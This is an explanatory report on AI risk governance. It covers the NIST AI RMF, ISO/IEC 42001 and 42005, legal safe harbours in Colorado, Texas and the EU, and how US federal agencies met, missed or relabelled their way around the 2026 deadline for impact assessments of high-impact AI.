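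Another profile, for critical infrastructure such as power networks, is still being planned. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want it to cover systems that must fail safely or keep working in a reduced form, and to help operators tell developers and suppliers exactly what makes a system trustworthy enough to use. A welfare office has a similar need when it buys software, but the profile isn't meant for benefits. The draft Cyber AI Profile from December 2025 is a profile of NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, although it also builds on the AI RMF, according to National Law Review.

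Manage 4.3 calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors, but it doesn't specify whether the vendor or the welfare office should write to the families whose payments stopped. Work on incidents could eventually make this subcategory more practical. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop, which lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is done, the office should specify in its contract with the vendor who will notify the families.

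"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with it. NIST is updating its communications to match, and now uses "SI" even for ordinary software. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an old topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name. Guidance may use either term, so it helps to search for both, but the new name doesn't change the framework's subcategories.

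### How organisations use it, and whether they only do so on paper

An organisation that claims to follow the framework might have met all 72 subcategories or only six. When the framework came out, Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) quoted Navrina Singh, chief executive of the start-up Credo AI, who praised the Govern function and saw applying Map, Measure and Manage to specific uses as the next step. This was one executive's view of her own customers on launch day, so it is weak evidence of what happened later. But organisations may well begin with Govern because it is easier. A welfare office can write an AI policy in a few weeks, whereas checking a random sample of unflagged applications takes months and may produce unwelcome results.

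NIST also links to examples of organisations that use the framework. These can give beginners ideas, but organisations that have done the work badly are unlikely to offer themselves as examples. The framework's section on effectiveness describes the benefits that users can expect. Neither the examples nor the expected benefits can show whether adopting the framework leads organisations to harm fewer people.

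The framework's text partly supports the criticism that organisations can adopt it only on paper. Of the 18 subcategories in Map, 15 call for documentation. A consultant could write most of those documents without meeting an investigator or an applicant, and the organisation could present them to customers or, in some US states, use them in a legal defence. The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, so it could choose one that its systems already meet.

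But other subcategories require more than documents. Measure 2.3 calls for showing how the system performs in conditions similar to actual use, and Manage 2.4 calls for ways of switching a system off that the organisation actually applies. Written records are also useful because an auditor or a court can compare them with what happened. If the welfare office recorded a limit of 1.25 and launched at 1.71, its own file would be the best evidence against it. A stricter framework might also have had fewer users, since adoption is voluntary.

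This reply is convincing for an organisation that has applied the framework to its systems, but it doesn't help anyone tell such an organisation from one that has only written policies. A customer or auditor can check by picking one high-risk system from the inventory and asking for its latest error rates by group, the signed decision to deploy it, and the date somebody last tested the off switch. An organisation with only written policies will have trouble producing any of them.

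## How the assessment fits ISO/IEC 42001, and what following a standard proves in law

ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics as NIST's framework, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the ISO standard. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and it requires them to carry out impact assessments, which NIST's framework does not.

### What a management system standard requires

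A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work, such as product quality or information security. A management system standard sets requirements for that system, not for the product. A bakery with a certified quality system can still sell a bad loaf, but it should have a way to find out, and to trace and correct the cause.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), requires a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. The welfare office would first decide which activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It would then assess the risks and choose and apply safeguards. After that it would monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the system and correct any problems. ISO's other management system standards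 use the same clause numbers and headings, so an office that already follows one for information security can extend its existing audits and records to cover AI.

The office itself decides what its management system covers. It must consider its legal duties and the needs of the people affected, and write the scope down, but it could still include the chatbot and leave out the software that scores applicants. Anyone shown a certificate should therefore check its scope first.

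### Where the impact assessment comes in

Two clauses deal directly with the impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to define a process for it. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from a company that sells compliance products, explains that the assessment has to consider misuse as well as use, and that the organisation uses the results to manage its AI risks. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed, and to keep the results.

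The results then feed into most of the other clauses:

| Clause | What the organisation does | Example from the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2 and 8.2 | Considers the results in its AI risk assessment | It records how many stopped payments it expects each year |
| 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Chooses safeguards, and gets management to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk | Payments continue during checks |
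| 9.1 | Monitors and measures | It calculates false positive rates for each group |
| 9.2 | Audits itself | An auditor from another team compares payment records with the promise |
| 9.3 | Has senior managers review the system | They learn that the appeals line has lost half its staff |
| 10.2 | Corrects failures and removes their causes | It changes the setting that stopped some payments automatically |

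In the last row, paying the families what they are owed corrects the failure, but it will happen again next month unless somebody also changes the setting. An auditor would look for evidence of both the payments and the change.

Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. Four of them concern impact assessment: the process (A.5.2), the records (A.5.3), effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) and effects on society (A.5.5). According to ISMS.online's *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, another vendor's guide, the process should identify what triggers an assessment, such as a change in the system's purpose or in the sensitivity of its data.

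An organisation can leave out an Annex A control if it gives its reasons in its statement of applicability, but it can't leave out clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 this way. An office that excluded A.5.5 because its software "has no societal impact" would still have to assess effects on society under clause 6.1.4, and a good auditor would ask how it had concluded that there was no impact.

The standard lets the organisation choose the length of its "planned intervals", such as one year or three, much as the US federal memo leaves the choice to the agency. An office that wants yearly assessments has to write that into its own process, and an auditor can then hold the office to it.

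### ISO/IEC 42005 and two related standards

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment process but, by design, gives no specific guidance on how to run one. That guidance is in ISO/IEC 42005, which has one main part on the process and another on documenting the assessment.

The part on the process covers when to assess, who is responsible, how to analyse and report the results, who approves them, and how to monitor and review them afterwards. It also covers setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and scales for rating impacts. The welfare office's limit of 1.25 for the ratio of false positive rates would fit there, because the office set it before testing.

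The part of the guidance on the assessment document has headings for the usual topics, such as the system's uses, its data and the people affected, as well as for algorithms and models, failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures that address harms and benefits. It has no separate headings for the present process or the alternatives without AI, so an office that only fills in the headings could fail to consider whether a clearer form would work instead of an AI system. Annexes explain how to use the guidance with ISO/IEC 42001 and how to align the assessment with others, such as a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and offer an example template.

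An organisation can't get certified against ISO/IEC 42005, because it contains guidance and no requirements for an auditor to check. If a vendor advertises "42005 certification", the buyer should ask who awarded it and what they checked. IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the catalogue entry for the standard, lists a price of 181 Swiss francs for 39 pages. A small town can afford that, but an applicant checking whether the town followed the guidance may not want to pay it.

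ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks across an organisation, including the wider risk assessment that uses the impact assessment's results. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the companies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a certificate covers

ISO does not issue certificates itself, so an organisation hires a certification body, which first checks the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between full audits. This yearly audit is different from a yearly impact assessment. The auditor looks at only a sample of the organisation's work, so a ministry with 300 AI systems could pass several audits before an auditor opened the file on a particular system.

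The auditor mainly checks whether the organisation meets the standard's requirements and follows its own rules. Suppose the welfare office had set its fairness limit at 2 instead of 1.25 and launched the software with a ratio of 1.71. An auditor might question how the office chose the limit, but the standard contains no number to compare it with. If the office had set the limit at 1.25 and launched with the same ratio without a written exception, the auditor should report that it failed to follow the process. Applicants in group B would face the same number of needless investigations in both cases.

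A certificate is evidence about the organisation, but it is weak evidence of whether any one system is safe or fair. ISO/IEC claims only that an organisation conforming to the standard can produce evidence of its responsibility and accountability. It also notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect.

A certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a certified vendor should be able to name the person responsible for bias testing and find last year's results, which many uncertified vendors can't do. The welfare office should ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and the latest impact assessment of the product it is buying. The office still needs the vendor's test results and its own, because the certificate doesn't cover how the office's investigators use the score.

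### Using one file for ISO and NIST

An organisation that follows both frameworks can keep most of its evidence in one place. ISO/IEC 42001 even refers readers to NIST's framework for how the roles of the people involved relate to the stages of a system's life. The following matches are approximate:

| Evidence | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | Map 1.1 | Clause 4.1 and control A.9.4 |
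| Likely effects on people and society | Map 5.1 | Clause 6.1.4 and controls A.5.4 and A.5.5 |
| Error rates for each group | Measure 2.11 | Clause 9.1 and control A.6.2.4 |
| Remaining risk | Manage 1.4 | Clause 6.1.3 |
| Monitoring in use | Manage 4.1 | Control A.6.2.6 |
| Suppliers' responsibilities | Govern 6.1 | Control A.10.3 |

The welfare office could label its table of false positive rates with references to both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so that one update serves both. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor will also ask for the scope, the statement of applicability, the internal audit programme, the minutes of the management review and the records of corrected failures. An office could follow NIST's framework conscientiously without producing any of these in the required form.

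The certificate doesn't prove that the office follows NIST's framework either, since the auditor never checked it against the subcategories. NIST calls for considering workable alternatives without AI, for example, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no separate clause for that. The office should keep its comparison with the clearer form in the file even if the auditor never asks to see it.

### Two ideas of risk

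ISO/IEC defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 identifies what could help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its risk management rules for providers concern health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of the provider's objectives.

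Suppose the welfare office's only AI objective is to reduce overpayments by a tenth. Unexpectedly large savings would count as a risk under ISO's definition, even though they are welcome. A wrongly flagged applicant who borrows money for three weeks and never complains would not affect the objective. The AI Act's definition of risk covers her lost payments, because they are a harm, but not the savings.

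ISO/IEC 42001 requires the office's impact assessment to identify the effect on the applicant. The office must then consider the result in its risk assessment, which covers consequences for individuals and society as well as for the organisation. But the office still decides how much harm to accept. It could give harm to applicants more weight by adopting a second objective, such as "no eligible applicant loses a payment because of a flag". Clause 6.2 requires the organisation to track progress towards its objectives, so each such loss would count as a failure to meet one of them.

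*prEN 18286*, a draft management standard from the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, takes a different approach. It explains that quality can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A provider can add its own objectives but can't replace the legal ones.

### Legal credit in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's repealed 2024 act would have rewarded companies in two ways for following a framework, and other legislatures may copy them. First, if a deployer complied with its duties under the act, including the impact assessment and the yearly discrimination review, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted this presumption with evidence, such as error rates the company had ignored.

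A certificate alone would not have earned a company this presumption. The Colorado General Assembly required deployers to have a reasonable risk management programme, judged by NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the company's size, the nature of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. A certified company would still have lost the presumption if it had skipped the assessment.

The second was a complete defence for a company that found and fixed its own violation. The company had to discover the violation through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, or with one the attorney general had designated.

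In the earlier example, an employer's software rejects qualified people over 50 twice as often as younger ones. The employer could have used the defence if it had found and corrected this in its yearly review, but not if it had first learned of the problem from the attorney general. The defence therefore gave companies a reason to look for problems they might have preferred not to know about.

The wording was weaker. The first option required compliance with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST's framework sets no threshold for compliance, so a company and the attorney general could have disagreed over what compliance meant. The act also referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, which meant that NIST could have changed the Colorado defence by revising its framework, without a vote in the state legislature. The act didn't define "cure" either, so an employer might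 have claimed to have cured a violation by fixing the software, while doing nothing for the people it had already rejected.

Both provisions applied only to actions by the attorney general, and the company had to prove the defence. A rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have faced either.

Texas's House Bill 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a similar defence. A defendant isn't liable if it discovers its violation through feedback, through testing, or by following guidelines from state agencies. Discovering it through an internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001. A company could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies, but a court would have to decide.

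The choice of profile is odd because many high-risk systems, such as software that scores applicants, don't generate text or images. The defence also matters less than it did in Colorado. Texas doesn't require companies to carry out impact assessments, and it bans only intentional discrimination, so a worse result for one group isn't enough by itself to break the law. An internal review will rarely reveal to a company that it discriminated on purpose, although a head office might find that one of its branches did. The attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, whether or not they follow a framework.

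### The European presumption

Under the EU AI Act's original *Article 40*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, following a European standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. For example, following a standard on logging creates no presumption that the training data meets the Act's quality requirements.

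The European Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks the standard against the act and submits the reference for publication only if the standard accurately reflects the law. Once a provider has the presumption of conformity, an authority that disagrees has to show where the system falls short. Providers can still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way, but this usually takes more work.

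ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in May 2024 the AI Office considered the standard only partly consistent with the act's final text, so it is not among those meant to support the act. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Information technology* lists a 2026 Slovenian edition called SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001, a newer label that could mislead buyers. "EN" means that the European bodies have adopted the text as a European standard, not that the Commission has cited it under the AI Act.

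The first standard written for the act is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274. A company that followed it in August would have had a useful guide but no presumption of conformity. Sellers don't always make this clear; in July BSI, the UK's standards body, announced its edition as already "providing presumption of conformity".

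It is harder to determine how far the presumption reaches for EN 18286. The original Article 40 links it to the act's requirements for the AI system itself, which the European Commission's draft request for standards identifies as Articles 9 to 15, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, in the next section of the act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) makes a more careful claim than BSI does, describing the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17. Each such standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the act, and a provider should read that annex and the Commission's decision before relying on the presumption.

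The welfare office gets little direct benefit from any of this. EN 18286 is for providers, so the office would use it only if it built its own software. Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), is in the same section of the act as Article 17. The original Article 40 mentions neither article, so on that wording no standard can give a deployer a presumption that its FRIA is adequate. ISO/IEC 42005 can help the office write a better FRIA, but a supervisor who finds a serious harm missing doesn't have to accept the FRIA because it followed the template.

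### The unfinished European standards

Most of the other standards are unfinished. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 under development. Several of the published ones are technical reports or cover other subjects, such as the competence of AI ethicists. The most important draft for impact assessment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment in May, as did a draft on logging.

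The delay is one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union also blames it in part for a heavier compliance burden than expected. Providers faced requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to meet them.

To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a draft skip its final formal vote if national members approve it at the comment stage (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Any comments received at that stage wait for the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary, and keep the comment stage open to everyone with an interest. But if a charity points out that a draft overlooks people who can't read the notice they get, the first version could still contain that fault when it becomes the route to a legal presumption. The Commission's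 review might miss the problem because it checks the draft against the act, and the charity's point may concern something the act doesn't mention.

Few outsiders can follow how the drafts change. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called on the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, after an inquiry that also examined how inclusive it was. In a related case in 2024, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The presumption is hard to defend if the people whose rights it affects can't read the standards behind it.

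### Should the law reward following a standard?

Supporters of standards can point out that general duties leave companies unsure what to do. "Reasonable care" might mean a week of testing to one employer and six months to another, and neither will know who was right until a court decides. A standard gives both employers a target. CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, credits EN 18286 with turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. This endorsement carries some weight because ANEC's members gain nothing from cheaper compliance, although ANEC helped to write the standard.

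Legal credit can also affect budgets. A compliance manager will find it easier to get money to check 1,600 applications per group if the company's lawyers expect the results to help in court. Without that credit, the lawyers may advise against testing because a bad result could become evidence for the other side.

The objection is that companies will do whatever earns the credit at the lowest cost. As with NIST's framework, writing policies is much cheaper than testing, so if documents are enough, companies will write them and skip the testing. The certification body also has a reason to be lenient, since the company pays it and can choose another. Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006 are supposed to limit this, but the company still pays the certification body under both.

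The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because laws can give credit for different things. Colorado's defence required a company to have found and cured a violation, which takes more than paperwork. The state's presumption depended partly on documents, although the attorney general could have rebutted it with evidence of actual results. A law that accepted a certificate as proof of reasonable care would be much worse than either, since a certificate can cover an organisation even if no auditor has examined its worst system.

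Under the EU's approach, the Commission checks each standard before citing it, and the standard has to address the law's requirements instead of the company's own objectives. Both are advantages over a general reference to "recognised frameworks". But a standard for every sector can hardly contain an error limit for welfare payments, so its value will depend largely on whether it requires providers to choose defensible limits and report results for the groups affected. National members should press for both requirements in the draft on risk management before it becomes final.

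A legislature that wants to give companies credit for following a standard could ask that a company's file on the system in dispute include recent error rates by group, the limits the company had set beforehand, and evidence that it fixed the problems it found.

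## What US federal agencies did when told to assess high-impact AI or stop using it

The main reason to require impact assessments is that they might change what organisations deploy. In a large recent case, OMB's 2025 memo gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices, including an impact assessment, for each high-impact use of AI, or stop that use.

### What would count as a changed decision

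An assessment can change a decision without ending the project. Some changes help the people affected much more than others, and some hardly show up in the AI use inventories that federal agencies publish each year.

| Change | Example from the welfare office | What a federal inventory would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The office switches off the scores | "Retired", for one year |
| Narrowed | It uses the scores in only one district | Possibly a move back to "pilot" |
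| Delayed | It launches in September instead of April, after the vendor fixes a fault | "Pre-deployment", like any slow project |
| Modified | Payments continue during checks | At most, a "yes" in the field on fail-safes |
| Relabelled | It decides that the scores are not high-impact | A different risk category |

Relabelling a system as no longer high-impact doesn't change the scores or letters that applicants get. It may correct a mistaken classification, but it isn't evidence that an assessment made anything safer.

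The inventories also miss projects that agencies drop early. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list the AI uses they are developing, buying, piloting or running, and those they have retired. A use counts as retired only if it was in the previous year's inventory. If a team started a project in February, assessed it in May and dropped it in June, it would not appear in the inventory. Stopping a bad project at that stage wastes little money and harms nobody, so the inventories probably undercount the most useful changes. Outsiders also could not check an agency's claim that its assessments had stopped many bad ideas early.

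For deployed high-impact uses, agencies fill in nine more fields about risk. Seven are multiple choice, including one on whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. No field covers what the agency changed because of the assessment, although one covers how the agency took account of feedback from users and the public.

### The first deadline, in 2024

Friedler and Selbst point out that the Biden and Trump memos both told agencies to stop using AI that didn't meet the minimum practices. The Biden memo's deadline came first, on 1 December 2024. By the middle of that month, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, and 206 of them had received extensions of up to a year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). The CIO Council's *AI in Action* (2024) said OMB granted extensions "in select cases",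 but about nine in ten of the identified uses received one.

Agencies reported completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, but only about half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out. A use that lacked even one required practice needed an extension. When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical government work, so the threat to stop non-compliant systems was weakest for those that agencies depended on most.

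The Trump memo replaced the Biden memo in April 2025, before the longest extensions ran out, and gave agencies another year. The two memos required largely similar practices, so by April 2026 agencies had had two years to adopt them.

### The 2025 inventory

The government's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445 (12%) as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

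Reported growth since 2024 varies because OMB kept updating the 2024 list. Government Executive calculated a 105% increase from the 1,757 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), as it stood on 17 December. The think tank Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. That is consistent with growth from the 2,133 uses in a later version, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which included four more agencies and is the better baseline.

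Even 69% probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it had begun to report research projects, the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

The agency counts also differ. Government Executive counted 56 agencies and Brookings counted 41. Neither explains the difference, but Brookings counted agencies that documented individual uses, so the larger figure may include agencies that reported to OMB without listing any uses.

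Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across 2024 and 2025 to see whether agencies had changed their risk labels. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 had a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 did not. Eight other uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. The 32 downgraded uses include nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department, and at least one downgraded tool helped FBI field offices sort threats by urgency.

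The new memo had changed the definition, and in more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The downgrades are therefore weak evidence of what agencies learned from assessing their systems. The matched uses also include only 207 of the 351 that agencies had flagged by January 2025. Many entries lack a stable identifier, so it is hard to tell whether agencies renamed, retired or deleted the other 144.

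### Does the 85% figure describe compliance?

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It published this figure on 15 April 2026, 12 days after the deadline, so readers could easily mistake the figure for the share of systems that missed the deadline.

The figure seems mostly to describe the situation beforehand. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January. According to OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, OMB built the combined list from what agencies had posted and last updated it on 14 April.

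The VA's entries support this reading. Around the deadline, the VA filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Agencies had 445 high-impact uses in total, deployed or not, so the VA's 90 made up at least 20% of the deployed ones, and at most 80% could have been incomplete. Brookings must therefore have used the VA's older entries, unless it judged some of the completed fields inadequate.

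Some assessments were unfinished, though a blank field alone doesn't prove that nobody did the assessment. Before the deadline, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that several parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments and described the work as in progress.

### What agencies reported in April 2026

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table summarises the main answers and inventory changes reported in FedScoop's article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

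| Agency | What it reported or posted | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | Stopped or delayed |
| Labor | Paused or ended any use that fell short, but gave no number | Stopped or delayed |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, but gave no number | Stopped |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Stopped |
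| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact | Relabelled |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use as not high-impact | Relabelled |
| General Services Administration | Ended nothing, and published an inventory without risk levels | None visible |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply | Unknown |

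The agencies' statements don't always match their inventories. A State Department spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any use, but its inventory showed one as retired. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as still in development and the independent review as incomplete. The Labor Department's claim to have paused or ended every non-compliant use is impossible to check because its previous inventory had no risk levels. Its new inventory lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

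Energy's relabelling looks fairly defensible, because the two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, are general office tools that wouldn't normally decide anything about a member of the public. The EPA relabelled a records management system. Still, both agencies made these changes around the deadline, and a lower label exempts a system from all seven practices.

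The EPA also had one deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet all the requirements. Under the memo, the agency should have stopped using it. The EPA in effect extended its own deadline, telling FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI uses and would take any corrective action needed.

The VA's four withdrawals are the clearest figure in the table, but they may be ordinary turnover. They are about 4% of the 94 high-impact uses it had deployed. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies had retired roughly 9% of the uses they listed, most of which were never high-impact. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different periods and kinds of system, but agencies clearly drop a lot of AI without a deadline forcing them to.

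### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had generally filled in the risk fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses, which were at various stages. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July with the uses that had lacked this information.

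The most promising change was at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which retired its "Hurricane Score", a model that since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. An impact assessment should closely examine any system that scores people to predict misconduct. But FedScoop reports no official reason for the retirement, and the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter could only guess that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. ICE also retired a high-impact tool for screening CVs, months after deploying it in January.

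Other changes were less welcome. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the risk fields, which had all read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, or it may only have changed the label in the inventory. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased risk information it had already entered. The Transportation Security Administration deleted its entry for a customer service assistant.

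DHS did upgrade one use, a screening tool called Answer Engine, to high-impact and described its safeguards, but it marked the appeal process as "not applicable". Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, disagreed because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or refused travel.

In its two checks, FedScoop identified nine high-impact uses that agencies had retired or moved back to an earlier stage: four at the VA, one at State and four at DHS. It identified at least five that agencies had relabelled. The true totals are higher, since Labor and NASA gave no numbers. FedScoop did not report that an impact assessment's findings had prompted any of the nine changes.

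### Relabelling through "principal basis"

Agencies can also avoid the requirements by never applying the high-impact label. The 2025 inventory has a category for uses that OMB's memo presumes are high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. FedScoop counted 110 such uses, or about one for every four that agencies did class as high-impact. Wirtschafter found that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

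ICE's ELITE tool, made by Palantir, shows how much can depend on those words. It extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check the addresses before deciding what to do. FedScoop quotes DHS's reasoning that the output is "limited to normalized address data" and isn't a principal basis for anything that significantly affects people. But a wrong address may send officers to a stranger's door, even though the address doesn't determine whether they arrest someone. An impact assessment would have to consider the effect on that stranger.

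In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, used similar reasoning to advise agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact and so needs no impact assessment, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). OPM argued that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

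Starr's argument is reasonable for some of these uses, such as drafting job announcements. It is much weaker for evaluating applicants, because it depends on how carefully officials review the AI's output. If an official reads only the summaries of the ten applicants that the software recommends, nobody has independently reviewed the other 290. An agency could test how much officials rely on the software, using the methods that would show whether the welfare office's investigators rely on a score, but OPM's advice removes the duty to do so. ICE had classed its own CV screening tool as high-impact, but after OPM's memo another agency could buy a similar tool and conclude that it needs no assessment.

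Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis. Her test would cover more systems and require more paperwork, even for systems that hardly matter, but agencies would find it harder to argue that a system isn't covered.

### Waivers

Agencies have made little visible use of waivers. FedScoop examined 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025. Seventeen addressed waivers, but none confirmed that the agency had granted one. After the April deadline, FedScoop found that the Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool wasn't classed as high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

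One explanation is that few agencies needed waivers, and another is that relabelling a system is easier than using a waiver. A waiver covers only the practices it names and requires annual reporting, whereas the DHS inventory shows that an agency can relabel a system without publishing a reason.

*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in effect since September lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this consistency requirement will restrain an officer who wants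 to justify a waiver.

### How complete the public records are

An agency can fill in every field of its AI inventory without revealing much about its systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO did not establish whether the systems work. The inventory lists Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE officers use to identify people, as high-impact and sufficiently monitored, but gives no error rate or monitoring results. ICE states that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app.

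Other uses are missing from the public inventories. The DHS inspector general found 66 that the department had left out without a formal justification. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the inspector general also found that DHS had documented 13 uses at least a year late and had no standard process for verifying compliance. Records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. In August 2026 the FBI's top AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number it had listed publicly, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* page.

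Agencies may lawfully withhold some uses, and the FBI may have approved new ones since its last inventory. But the gaps are largest in law enforcement, where a wrong result can lead to an arrest. A count based on public entries could therefore miss many of the stopped and relabelled systems that matter most.

### What the assessments can take credit for

The deadline almost certainly made agencies document more. The VA filled in its risk fields, Labor added risk levels, and DHS eventually completed most of its entries. The deadline probably also led some agencies to stop or pause systems, since Labor and NASA both say they removed uses that did not meet the requirements.

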